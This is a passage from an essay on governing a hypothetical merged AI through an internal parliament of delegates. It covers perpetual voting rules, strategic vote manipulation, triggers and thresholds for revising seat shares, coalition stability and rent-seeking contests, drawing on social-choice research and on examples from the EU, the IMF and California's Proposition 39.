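Nobody who understood the rule would buy this insurance. The owners in Lloyd's model buy it only because they are assumed to expect enforcement. This false belief doesn't wrong them, because they are imaginary owners inside one person's deliberation, but the parties to a merger would read the rule before signing.

Lloyd similarly claims that if the agent fails to spend the early money on D as the owners agreed, it should still spend the later money on F, because theory 1's owner did determine what the agent ought to have done. A real party that had been promised D and received nothing would not accept this as a substitute for D.

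How far old promises still hold should therefore depend on why the shares were revised. If the designers have concluded that a moral theory is probably false, they have little reason to keep honouring promises to its delegates in full. If a party's share has fallen because its population shrank or its forecasts failed, that is no reason to discount the favours it did for others, and the merged AI should return them in full. Delegates could also settle this in each contract, for example by stating how much a party is still owed if its share falls by half. Without such terms, a party that expected to lose weight would demand that its favours be returned at once, and the parliament would lose many of the gains from trading votes across decisions.

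## Raising the weight of those who keep losing

A voting rule can do some of this repaying automatically, so nobody has to remember a favour or trust a promise. In perpetual voting, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, a group makes a long series of decisions, and voters gain weight when they lose and give it up when they win. This counteracts the build-up of weight with one party that revision by predictive success can produce.

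### How the weights move

In each decision, every voter approves one or more options, and wins if the group picks one of them. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, study a family of rules called weighted approval methods. All voters start with a weight of 1. The group picks the option whose supporters have the most weight in total, then updates every weight using the record of past decisions. In the basic version, only a voter's previous weight and latest result matter:

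new weight = f(old weight) after a loss, where f never lowers a weight

new weight = g(old weight) after a win, where g never raises one

One of the simplest rules is Perpetual PAV, short for Proportional Approval Voting:

weight = 1 / (1 + number of past wins)

Perpetual Consensus is more complicated, because it charges the winners for each decision. Every weight rises by 1, and the winners then pay n between them, where n is the number of voters:

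new weight = old weight + 1 after a loss

new weight = old weight + 1 − n/s after a win

Here s is the number of voters with positive weight who backed the winning option. Voters whose weight is zero or less have no influence on the decision and have no weight deducted.

### Sixty, thirty and ten

Suppose three blocs hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the votes and always disagree. Under majority rule, the largest bloc wins all of the first ten decisions. Under Perpetual PAV, each bloc's strength is its share divided by one plus its number of past wins, and the strongest bloc wins the decision. In the table, ties go to the larger bloc.

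| Decision | Large bloc | Middle bloc | Small bloc | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | Large |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 10 | Large |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 10 | Middle |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 10 | Large |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 10 | Large |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 10 | Middle |
| 7 | 12 | 10 | 10 | Large |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Large |
| 9 | 8.6 | 10 | 10 | Middle |
| 10 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 10 | Small |

The blocs win six, three and one of the ten decisions. Breaking the ties differently would change the order but not the totals. Perpetual Consensus, applied to ten voters in the same proportions, gives the same totals, but the smallest bloc wins the seventh decision instead of the tenth.

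Taking turns satisfies fewer people overall. The sequence in the table satisfies 46 percent of voters on average, while majority rule satisfies 60 percent every time. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) studies how large this loss can get. When there are about as many decisions as voters, the best possible total satisfaction can exceed the best proportional total by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of voters. If the rule only has to give every sufficiently large and united group one win, the loss fades as decisions increasingly outnumber voters. Under stronger requirements, it can last much longer.

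Perpetual PAV changes the weights after every decision, but only to keep each bloc's long-run influence at its original share. If the founders had set shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent, the same formula would have produced four, four and two wins. They would still have to decide whether to base those shares on credence, population or something else.

### Proportionality and dry spells

Lackner and Maly compare rules using several formal tests. A rule has simple proportionality if, when n voters with unchanging preferences make n decisions, each group wins as many decisions as it has members. A rule bounds dry spells if it guarantees that no voter will lose more than some fixed number of decisions in a row. A third test requires that unanimous decisions have no effect on the outcomes of other decisions. The last two tests are the lower and upper quotas. A bloc with 10 percent of the votes is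 due 2.5 wins in 25 decisions, so the lower quota guarantees it at least two and the upper quota allows it at most three.

| Rule | Simple proportionality | Unaffected by unanimous decisions | Bounded dry spells | Lower quota | Upper quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perpetual PAV | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Reset | No | No | Yes | No | No |
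| Perpetual Phragmén | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rotating Dictator | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Perpetual Reset adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. Perpetual Phragmén treats each win as a load that some of its supporters must carry, and favours groups that have carried little so far. Under Rotating Dictator, voters take turns deciding.

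Perpetual PAV's failure on unanimous decisions could matter a great deal in a merged AI, because its value systems might agree about most things. Suppose the three blocs first make 90 unanimous decisions. Each then has 90 wins, so the large bloc's strength is 60/91 and the middle bloc's is 30/91. The large bloc would win the next 91 disputed decisions before its strength fell to the middle bloc's. Under Perpetual Consensus, a unanimous decision adds 1 to every weight and also subtracts 1 from it, so adding such decisions to the agenda would have no effect.

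Losing streaks under Perpetual PAV can be just as long. Suppose the small bloc sides with the large one for 100 decisions, and the two win 70 of them. The large and middle blocs then become allies, leaving the small bloc alone. It would lose about 580 decisions in a row. By then it would have won about 10 percent of all decisions, which is proportional but hardly makes up for having no say for most of that time.

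Lackner and Maly prove that a rule cannot limit the length of dry spells, or runs of consecutive losses, if its weights depend only on each voter's number of past wins or only on their number of past losses. Under Perpetual Reset with n voters, nobody loses 2n − 2 decisions in a row, so the longest possible dry spell for ten voters is 17. Rotating Dictator has the lowest limit on dry spells, but Lackner and Maly consider it unacceptable because only one voter's wishes count in each decision.

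### How many losses are unavoidable

A rule that guarantees short dry spells can still let a voter lose nearly every decision, for example by winning only one in every 18. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, ask whether a rule can keep everyone's total losses low. If two people disagree every time, one of them must lose at least half the decisions, so the answer depends on the conflict number, C. With two options per decision, C is the largest number of decisions in which any pair of voters has no option they both approve.

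For T decisions with two options each, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that some rule keeps every voter's losses to about

√(T × C)

apart from logarithmic factors. If C stays the same, 100 times as many decisions bring only about ten times as many losses. No rule can do much better. With 10,000 decisions and 200 voters, preferences can be arranged so that no pair conflicts more than once and yet somebody must lose at least 50 times.

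Majority rule does far worse. Suppose one person approves only pizza every week, two different people each week approve only curry, and everyone else approves both. The pizza lover never conflicts with anyone more than once but loses every vote. Always siding with whoever has lost most often also fails, because it can impose a loss on everyone else to please one person, and somebody can still lose half the time.

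The proof of the best bound doesn't provide a practical rule, since finding one by brute force takes exponential time. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also give a simple rule with a somewhat weaker guarantee, under which losses grow roughly with T^(2/3). The rule multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor after each loss and picks the option whose opponents have the least total weight. These results would help value systems that can usually find an option acceptable to all of them. For blocs that always disagree, C equals T and the bound doesn't rule out losing every time.

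### Votes for people who are absent

All these rules assume that everybody votes on every decision. A merged AI would make far too many decisions for the people it serves to vote on them all, and absence distorts the weights. If the system records an absent voter as approving nothing, Perpetual Consensus counts every missed decision as a loss. Somebody who misses ten decisions returns with a weight of 11, when the average is 1.

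Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, tested a remedy in which a model trained on each person's past votes stands in when that person is away. They ran 100 simulations of 50 decisions each, with a majority of 14 voters and a minority of 6. Voters chose among five options, and a typical voter approved about two. Each option had five features, such as cost or feasibility. The stand-in estimated how much its voter cared about each feature and how good an option had to be for the voter to approve it.

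Without stand-ins, absence lengthened dry spells and made influence more unequal under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, a rule that favours voters whose wins have fallen below their due. Perpetual Phragmén was less affected. Majority voting sometimes became fairer, probably because the minority could win when enough of the majority stayed away. With stand-ins, fairness was usually close to its level under full turnout and stayed fairly stable until voters were absent more than half the time, which left the stand-in models too few votes to learn from.

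The simulation favoured the stand-ins because the simulated voters judged options by the same kind of formula that the models were built to fit, and because the voters' preferences never changed. In practice, a stand-in trained on old votes could reflect views that its owner has since given up.

### A fixed rule with proportional results

Designers could instead combine everyone's preferences into one model before the AI starts work. The usual method, averaging, tends to favour the majority. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used preferences learned from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. A single combined model made the same choice as majority approval in 84 percent of decisions, and both matched five proportional rules less often than they matched each other.

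Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show that a fixed model can be proportional if designers average in a different way. They study linear ranking rules, which score each item by multiplying its features by fixed weights and adding the results. Each person's preferred weights form an arrow, and its direction determines how that person would rank things. When items are spread evenly in all directions, two people rank a random pair the same way with probability

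1 − (angle between their arrows) / 180°

The angular mean is the arrow that minimises the sum of squared angles to each group's arrow, with each square multiplied by that group's share of the population. Suppose two groups, with 60 and 40 percent of the population, point in opposite directions. An ordinary average points the same way as the majority. For the angular mean, if x is the angle in degrees between the new arrow and the majority's, the sum is 0.6x² + 0.4(180 − x)², which is smallest at 72 degrees. The resulting ranking agrees with the majority on 60 percent of pairs and with the minority on 40 percent.

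| Angle between the groups | Ordinary average agrees with majority, minority | Angular mean agrees with majority, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 81%, 69% | 80%, 70% |
| 170° | 90%, 16% | 62%, 43% |
| 180° | 100%, 0% | 60%, 40% |

Baharav and colleagues prove that, when items are evenly spread, the angular mean agrees with each group on at least its share of pairs over the long run. The middle row also shows that a group's coefficient in a weighted sum can be a poor measure of its influence. A weighted sum would have to give the minority about 48 percent of the weight to agree with it on 40 percent of pairs.

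When the groups are exactly opposed, the compromise arrow points mostly towards features that neither group cares about. It then works much like a weighted coin toss, except that anybody can inspect it in advance. No fixed linear rule can guarantee proportionality within every batch of items it ranks, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

Baharav and colleagues also tested the method on preference data from kidney allocation, food donation and the Moral Machine. In the original data, people mostly agreed and every method did about equally well. The methods' results differed when the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most. The next table gives the worst-off voter's agreement as a multiple of that voter's proportional due.

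| Data | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Kidney allocation | 0.3 | 3.3 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 30 |

Proportional Sequential Borda fills a ranking one place at a time and cuts the weight of voters who have just got what they wanted. Changing the weights this way still worked much better than the best fixed rule. The kidney data came from 404 people, each due only 1/404 of the pairs, so a score of 3.3 means that the worst-off person agreed with less than 1 percent of the ranking. The guarantee would be more useful to a few large value systems than to hundreds of individuals.

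### Losing on purpose

If losing raises a party's weight, the party can gain by pretending to lose. In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) study voters who falsely oppose an option that is certain to win. Suppose all three blocs want the same outcome in the first decision and disagree about the next nine. Under Perpetual PAV, the middle bloc wins two of the nine if it votes honestly. If it pretends to oppose the shared outcome in the first decision, that outcome still wins by 70 to 30, and the bloc keeps its full weight and wins three of the nine.

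The trick can go wrong. Suppose all three blocs want the same option in each of the first three decisions, but the middle bloc votes against it every time. The other two blocs' combined strength falls from 70 to 35 and then to 23, while the middle bloc still has 30. On the third decision, the middle bloc therefore wins with an option that nobody wants.

Lackner and colleagues prove that this kind of manipulation is possible under every rule in the two broad classes they study, except the one that simply maximises total approvals. They also show that under most of the rules that decide issues one at a time, a false vote can reduce the voter's later wins even when it leaves the first result unchanged. In their simulations, free-riders gained more often than they lost, but the risk of losing was considerable. To know whether a false vote will help, a voter needs to know everyone's preferences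 on all the issues and solve a hard computational problem. Delegates inside one AI might know each other's preferences well, and with only a few of them the calculation could be easy.

Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, show that under weighted approval methods of this kind, a false vote never helps a voter in the current decision. It can only help in later ones, so parties that could not predict the agenda would be less tempted to vote falsely. Rotating Dictator removes the temptation, as does proportional chances voting without bargaining. Borodin and Lueger also prove that Rotating Dictator comes close to a strong form of proportionality over a long series of decisions. With ten voters and 100 decisions, every united group gets at least ten-elevenths of the wins it is due. If the delegates could trade their turns, they might also recover some of the compromises that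 a lone dictator would miss.

### Trivial and irreversible decisions

Perpetual voting usually counts every win equally. The small bloc's one win in ten might be on something it barely cares about, and it would then wait about ten decisions for the next. A rival that controlled the agenda could use up the bloc's weight on trivial motions just before an important one. The bloc could save its weight by pretending to oppose popular motions, but that would be the same tactic of staging losses.

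Storable votes, a method that Lackner and Maly contrast with perpetual voting, let voters openly save votes and use them on the decisions they care about most. This accounts for differences in stakes, but voters have to plan strategically when to use their votes to get a fair result. AI delegates might plan better than people, although a delegate that misjudged upcoming decisions could still run out of votes before an important one.

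Compensating losers with extra weight also requires later decisions in which they can use it. The usual guarantees multiply a group's share by the number of decisions and round down. Teh notes that an individual voter is therefore guaranteed nothing when there are fewer decisions than voters. In a single decision, even the bloc with 60 percent is guaranteed only 0.6 of a win, which rounds down to zero. If that decision permanently settles who controls the AI's hardware, extra weight afterwards may be useless to the losers.

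The opposite danger is that a long run of losses can give a small party the deciding vote on a high-stakes decision. In the first example, the small bloc wins the tenth decision against the wishes of the other 90 percent. That is reasonable if the AI is choosing its next research project, but not if it is choosing whether to release something it can never recall. Founders could limit perpetual voting to reversible, recurring decisions of similar importance and use another rule for the rest, such as bargaining with the Nash product. The parties would then have a strong reason to argue over which decisions counted as irreversible.

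## Who may start a revision, and by what majority

Perpetual voting keeps each party's long-run influence at the share the founders gave it. To change those shares, a merged AI needs a trigger, an event, date or vote that starts a revision. The four main kinds of trigger differ in who can block a change and how a party can exploit them.

| Trigger | What starts a revision | Who can block it | How a party can game it |
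|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic formula | New data, such as a census | Nobody, unless the parties can change the formula | Influencing the data, for example by making copies before a count |
| Scheduled review | A date | Anyone whose consent the new shares need | Stalling, if the old shares stay in force until the parties agree |
| Vote of the delegates | A motion | Any group with enough votes to defeat it | Gathering votes just before the motion |
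| Outside body | A decision by human owners or a commission | The body's members, or whoever appoints them | Choosing the members or misleading them |

### Letting a formula decide

If a formula revises the weights automatically, those who would lose from a revision can't delay it. The American constitution bases each state's seats in the House of Representatives on a census every ten years, but Congress once had to pass a law each time to reallocate them. After the 1920 census recorded a shift of people to the cities, Congress did not reallocate seats for the rest of the decade. A 1929 law made later reallocations automatic.

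The European Union has moved from negotiated weights to a formula. Under the Nice Treaty, agreed in 2000, each country had a fixed number of votes in the Council of Ministers. Germany and France had 29 each, although Germany had about 40 percent more people. Poland had 27, with less than half of Germany's population. A measure needed 73.9 percent of the votes to pass, according to Barberà and Jackson's work on the weights of nations. A 2003 draft constitution replaced the negotiated numbers with population and required the agreement of at least 55 percent of the countries, together holding 65 percent of the people.

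French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, but the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, kept both thresholds. The Polish government had argued for square-root weights, under which Poland would have lost less voting power, but it won only a delay. The new rule began in November 2014, and until March 2017 any country could ask for a vote under the old weights.

Member countries no longer have to negotiate their weights, which now follow population. When Britain left the EU in 2020, every remaining country's share of the population rose, and its weight rose with it. A country with a shrinking population cannot block the recalculation, but it can block a change to the formula, because that takes a treaty that every member must ratify.

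The parties to a merged AI could manipulate their data more easily than governments can manipulate their populations. Besides making copies, they might spend heavily just before their contributions were measured. Averaging contributions over several years would make such spending less rewarding. For example, a party that doubled its contribution for one year would raise its five-year average by only a fifth.

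### A review on a fixed date

A review date in the constitution guarantees that the parties will discuss the weights, but not that they will change them. The International Monetary Fund must review its members' quotas at least every five years. A member's quota determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. Any change needs 85 percent of the total votes and the consent of the member whose quota would change. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, so it can block any change by itself.

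In December 2010 the Fund's governors approved a package that would move more than 6 percent of the quota shares to emerging and developing countries. It took effect in January 2016, a month after the US Congress approved it. The sixteenth review ended in December 2023 with a 50 percent increase in every member's quota, which left the shares unchanged. The governors left any realignment to the seventeenth review, which the five-year rule requires them to finish by the end of 2028. The Fund has a quota formula that would roughly double China's share, but it is only a guide for the talks.

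The default after a failed review matters more than how often reviews take place, because it determines which side the required majority protects. Suppose parties A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 seats, a formula based on new data would give them 45, 30 and 25, and a change needs 85 votes. If the old shares stay in force until the parties agree, A can keep its five extra seats by refusing every proposal. If the formula's shares take effect unless 85 votes support an alternative, C can secure its gain, because A and B have only 80 votes between them.

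### One majority for business, another for amendments

Delegates could also vote on a revision whenever one of them proposed it. Whether the rules would last then depends on the majority required. Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, describe a constitution as a pair of numbers, (s, S). In a group of n voters, s is the number of votes needed to pass ordinary business, and S is the number needed to change s. In a parliament of 100 delegates, (51, 67) means a simple majority for ordinary business and two-thirds for amendments. A constitution is self-stable if, for every alternative threshold s′,

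number of voters who prefer s′ to s < S

In other words, the group would not vote, under its own amendment rule, to change how it votes.

Barberà and Jackson assume that voters don't yet know which motions they will support, but know how likely they are to favour a change over the status quo. A voter gets 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses. If everyone is equally likely to favour change, everyone prefers a simple majority, even when that likelihood is only 1 percent. In a future split of seven to three, each voter will probably be among the seven, so they all want the larger side to win, whether it favours change or the status quo.

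Voters can disagree about the threshold for a change when some are more likely than others to want one. In one example, four cautious voters each have a 1 percent chance of favouring a change, and six reformers each have a 99 percent chance. The reformers would prefer a threshold of four votes. If only three people want a change, they are probably all reformers, so each reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If four people want it, the chance is nearly two-thirds. By similar reasoning, the cautious voters would prefer a threshold of eight.

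Now suppose that a simple majority of six decides everything, including amendments. The six reformers can lower the threshold to four. But the four cautious voters can then raise it to eight, and the six reformers can't lower it again. The reformers end up worse off than before, because lowering the threshold for ordinary business also lowered it for amendments.

Some groups would never settle on a threshold. For example, suppose three of five voters want the threshold to be two, one wants three and one wants four. If it is two, the two voters who want a higher threshold can raise it to three. If it is three, the three who want two can lower it again. Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable threshold always exists if the constitution rules out thresholds below a simple majority, although it may be higher than a simple majority.

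A separate rule for amendments can make a voting threshold more stable. If the group of ten needed seven votes to change a threshold of six, the reformers would be one vote short. But a two-thirds requirement does not always prevent a change. In a group of 16 with five cautious voters and 11 reformers, the reformers have enough votes to lower the threshold for ordinary business from nine to six. The constitution that is self-stable in every group combines a simple majority for ordinary business with unanimity for amendments. The threshold that the median voter prefers is also self-stable if changing it takes at least a simple majority, but that threshold differs from group to group.

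Unanimity is much harder to reach on shares than on thresholds. Everyone might agree that a threshold is too high, but one party's share can rise only if another's falls, and a party with a veto would accept a smaller share only in return for something else. Parties may also abandon an amendment rule they can't satisfy. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) gives the example of the Articles of Confederation, which required all 13 American states to agree to an amendment. The constitution that replaced them needed only nine states to ratify it.

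### Proposition 39

A high threshold gives little protection if a smaller majority can change it. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the votes in a local election, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. Proposition 39, which lowered it to 55 percent, passed with 53.4 percent of the vote, as Barberà and Jackson report. That share would have been too small to approve a school bond under either threshold.

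Whenever changing the voting rule takes fewer votes (S) than passing a motion (s), a group with at least S votes but fewer than s can lower s and then pass the motion. For example, a merged AI would gain nothing from requiring 80 of 100 votes for an irreversible action if 51 delegates could repeal that requirement. Requiring the same number of votes to change the rule as to pass a motion prevents this, because a group too small to pass the motion is also too small to change the rule.

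The amendment rule needs protection too. Barberà and Jackson's definition covers changes to the threshold for ordinary decisions (s) but not to the threshold for amendments (S). *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) objects that most real constitutions, including those of the United States, Germany and China, allow the amendment rule to amend itself. In a merged AI, 67 delegates might lower the amendment threshold to 51 for convenience. A later group of 51 could then make changes that the original 67 would not have approved.

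### When votes are unequal

For their results, Barberà and Jackson assume that every voter has one vote. They acknowledge that this excludes bodies such as the IMF, and it also excludes a parliament whose parties hold 50, 30 and 20 seats. Azrieli and Kim (2016) study unequal votes in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules* and find that only a few rules of a very particular form are self-stable. In Gafni's description of that form, some voters have a veto and the rest do not, and the voters within each group have equal weight. A motion needs the support of every veto holder and a certain number of the others. The United Nations Security Council works roughly this way.

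The parliament with 50, 30 and 20 seats also fits the pattern, because every motion needs A and either B or C. Gafni proves that a rule of this kind is stable for any beliefs the parties share about future votes, as long as a party that would neither gain nor lose from a change votes against it. An amendment would pass only if both A and either B or C gained from it. But A and B already win whenever they agree, so a new rule could help one of them only when they disagree, and then the other would lose.

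If the seats are 40, 35 and 25, any two parties can pass a motion and no party has a veto. By the same argument, this rule is still safe from revision, because no two parties can both win more often under another one. But this now depends on how indifferent parties vote. Suppose each party is equally likely to support or oppose any motion, independently of the others.

| Rule | A wins | B wins | C wins |
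|---|---|---|---|
| Any two parties can pass a motion | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Either A or B can pass a motion alone | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| A decides everything | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A and B neither gain nor lose by moving from the first rule to the second, so they might vote for the change, perhaps because the second rule looks faster. C would then have no influence and would win only by luck. Under the second rule A can pass any motion alone, including one that makes A a dictator. Gafni proves that, when indifferent voters may vote either way, a series of such changes can lead from any rule that depends on more than one voter to dictatorship. If indifferent voters always keep the old rule, a pair of voters who must both agree can also hold power indefinitely.

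*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* assumes instead that each party wants as much power as possible. An amendment passes if, within a large enough coalition, at least one member gains power and none loses any. The paper argues that requiring every member to gain would be too strict, because the winners could compensate the rest. Under these assumptions, every stable rule gives at least one party a veto, and a rule that requires a simple majority for ordinary business and two-thirds for amendments is never stable. A constitution is certain to be stable if every amendment needs the consent of every party whose vote can affect ordinary business. That would protect C, but it would also let C block any revision that reduced its share.

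Parties can also change who holds the votes without passing an amendment. The closest existing counterpart to a parliament of software delegates may be a decentralised autonomous organisation, an online group whose voting rules run as computer code. Its members vote with tokens that they can usually buy and sell. According to research that Gafni cites, the balance of voting power shifted shortly before the decision in more than 14 percent of motions. An ordinary budget decision can also change shares. For example, paying interest in tokens enlarges the biggest holdings most. A merged AI could reduce the effect of late shifts by counting votes according to the shares on a date before anyone announced the motion.

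### When shares vote on shares

So far we have assumed that a party cares only about winning votes. It has more reason to want extra seats if each one also brings a benefit of its own, such as part of a budget or a chance of deciding under proportional voting. Suppose A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 seats, and 51 votes are enough to reallocate them. A and B could take all of C's seats and divide them so that A had 52 and B had 48. But A could then pass a second motion alone and take all of B's seats. If B foresees this, it will reject the first motion, even though it would gain 13 seats from it.

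Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, build a theory on this kind of foresight. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and a group with a majority of the power can permanently expel everyone else. The remaining members divide a fixed resource in proportion to their power, and nobody can make a binding promise about what happens next. A coalition lasts if no smaller group that could take it over would itself last.

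Two parties of unequal power never last under majority rule, because the stronger can expel the weaker. Three parties can last if no single one has a majority. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the other. If A and B expelled C, for example, and A were stronger than B, B would be next. B's fear of A therefore protects C, even if B has no sympathy for C's values. The same economists later extended this reasoning to constitutions. An arrangement can survive even if many members would prefer another, because the alternative would soon give way to something worse for them.

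The largest party isn't always safe. In one example, four parties have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest outweighs any two of the others, so nobody wants to be left in a group of three with it. The three weaker parties have a combined power of 12, which is enough to expel it, and none of them has a majority afterwards. If the powers are instead 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest can form a lasting coalition, so they expel the weakest.

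Acemoglu and colleagues also find that, under majority rule, adding a single member to a stable coalition generally makes it unstable. Suppose a stable merged AI with three parties admitted a fourth with 5 percent of the votes. The original three could expel the newcomer and return to their stable arrangement. A new value system would therefore need some protection other than the existing parties' caution about expelling members.

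### Equal halves

B's fear protects C only if A and B can't divide the seats equally. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model they can't, because power is fixed and A always has more. If seats can move, B could agree to expel C on condition that A and B end up with 50 each. A would gain 10 seats and B would gain 15. Neither could then take seats from the other, because a reallocation would need 51 votes. If B looks ahead, it would prefer this deal to the one offering 52 and 48, so C would be at risk of expulsion.

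Starting shares of 50, 25 and 25 would be safer for the small parties. They could not pass anything without A, which would hold 50 seats, and A would gain nothing by helping one of them take the other's seats and leave two equal halves. A would want more than 50 seats, but neither small party would help it get them, because A could then take the rest.

Jordan's *Pillage and property* studies games like this, in which a group's power depends on what it holds and a stronger group can rob a weaker one at no cost. Each balance of power that farsighted players can maintain contains only a finite number of divisions. Founders who set shares by credence or population would be choosing from infinitely many divisions and would be unlikely to pick a stable one by chance. They therefore need rules that protect whatever shares they choose.

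### A higher threshold may not protect the smallest party

Requiring a larger majority to reallocate seats can leave the smallest party worse off if the increase is moderate, as the example with 40, 35 and 25 seats shows, even though a larger majority is the obvious protection.

| Votes needed to reallocate seats | Can A and B take C's seats? | Could A then use its 52 seats to take B's? | Is C safe? |
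|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Yes | Yes | Only if A and B can't agree on 50 each |
| 67 | Yes | No | No |
| 76 | No | The case does not arise | Yes |

With a threshold of 67, A's 52 seats would not be enough to expel B, so B has much less to fear from helping A expel C. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that a larger required majority does not always produce a larger ruling coalition, because it can make a smaller one secure. But if ordinary business needed only a simple majority, A's 52 votes would win every time, so B might insist on 50 seats here as well.

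A threshold of 76 protects C because the others have only 75 votes between them. A threshold protects a party directly only if all the other parties together have too few votes to meet it. The IMF's 85 percent rule protects the United States, but not a country with 1 percent of the votes. Protecting a value system with 1 percent of the votes would take a threshold above 99 percent, which would give every party of that size a veto over every revision.

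Parties are also less tempted to expel one another when they need each other's judgement. Gafni considers ruling groups that decide by majority, where voters want a larger part of the spoils, which the members divide equally, and also want the group to make correct decisions. Only groups of one or two are stable if voters care only about the spoils, but the whole membership must rule if they care only about correct decisions, because larger groups make fewer mistakes.

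Between these extremes, more than one size can be stable. When the spoils have 60 percent of the weight and each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a ruling group of 217 and a dictatorship can both be stable. As individuals become more accurate, they gain less from consulting others, and the largest stable group shrinks. Highly capable delegates in a merged AI would therefore have less reason to stay together. They would have more reason if their abilities differed, because expelling one would mean losing knowledge the others lacked.

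### Limiting what delegates may propose

The founders could also keep some motions off the agenda. Koray and Slinko describe in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* why an unrestricted choice between voting rules is dangerous. Suppose three people use the Borda count, with 4 points for a first choice and 0 for a last. Two of them rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and the other ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Option b, the compromise, wins with 9 points, ahead of a with 8. The group then uses the Borda count to decide whether to keep that rule or make its first member a dictator, who would choose a. Two of the three people prefer a to b, so they vote for dictatorship, and it wins.

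Koray had already proved that this problem is general. When there are at least three options, dictatorships are the only rules that treat all options alike, respect unanimous preferences, and would always choose themselves over any rival. Koray and Slinko show that other rules can pass the test once a constitution limits which rivals the group may consider. The limits have to be well chosen, because admitting only rivals that always choose Pareto-optimal outcomes leaves just dictatorship and a rule that selects the Pareto-optimal outcome one particular voter likes least.

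For a merged AI, minimum shares would be a more practical limit. If no motion could leave any of three parties with fewer than 25 seats, no party could hold more than 50 or pass a motion alone. The parties could still reallocate the remaining 25 seats as evidence or populations changed. The IMF goes further by requiring each member's consent to a change in its own quota. With a 25-seat minimum, delegates could reduce a party's share without its consent but could not expel it, provided that they could not repeal the minimum by an ordinary amendment.

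### Leaving the decision to people outside

An outside body could enforce such limits or set the shares itself. AI developers already write and revise the documents that describe the values and behavior they want from their models, such as the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both companies have asked outsiders for comments, but they make the final decisions, and the models have no vote.

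This arrangement makes sense when the shares represent one owner's credences in different moral theories. If delegates could vote on their own shares in that case, they could keep the owner's old credences in place despite new evidence.

The case for an outside commission is weaker when the parties are states or independent AIs that gave up something to join. They would want to know who appointed its members and whether a rival could replace them. A commission appointed in proportion to the parties' shares would probably divide along the same lines as the parliament. Members who represented no party would be more neutral, but they would have to rely on others for information about populations, contributions or forecasts. If that information came from the merged AI, the delegates could influence the revision without voting on it.

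The parties could limit the commission to certifying the data for a formula they had all accepted, while any change to the formula would still need their consent. The commission would then have no say over how much weight population or contribution deserved, the question on which its members' own values would matter most. It would still have to decide questions such as whether two copies count as one person, and a party that stood to lose half its seats would probably not see that as a technical question.

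## Why shares become the thing parties fight over

A party that wins a motion gets its way once. A party that gains seats has a better chance of getting its way in every later decision, including later decisions about seats. Suppose each period's decisions are worth 100 in total, and the parties have a discount factor of 0.9, so that a unit next period is worth 0.9 of a unit now. A gain of 1 in every period is then worth

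1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 10

Under proportional chances voting, five extra seats out of 100 bring in an average of 5 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 50 in total, ten times as much as a single motion worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, which might suit an AI that expects to run for centuries, they would be worth 500.

A party may therefore reject good decisions to protect its seats. Suppose a motion would bring every party a one-off gain of 8 but take a seat from one. The seat is worth 10 to that party, so it votes against the motion. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites a similar finding by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate that elected leaders may turn down an investment that would more than pay for itself if it lowers their own chance of staying in power.

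### How much rivals would spend

Parties will also use up resources competing for seats. The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, and Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, sets out its simplest version. There are n equal rivals and a prize worth V. Each rival chooses how much to spend, and nobody gets their spending back. A rival's chance of winning is its fraction of the total spending, so a rival that spends x expects

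V × x / (total spending) − x

It pays to spend more until an extra unit of spending brings in exactly one unit of expected prize, which happens when

V × (the others' spending) / (total spending)² = 1

If all n rivals spend the same amount, the solution is x = (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend

(n − 1)V/n

Two rivals therefore together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two-thirds and ten spend nine-tenths. If three rivals compete for a prize of 90, each spends 20 and has a one-in-three chance of winning, so each expects a net gain of 10. Each would expect 30 if they all spent nothing and drew lots, but a rival that stopped spending while the others continued would win nothing.

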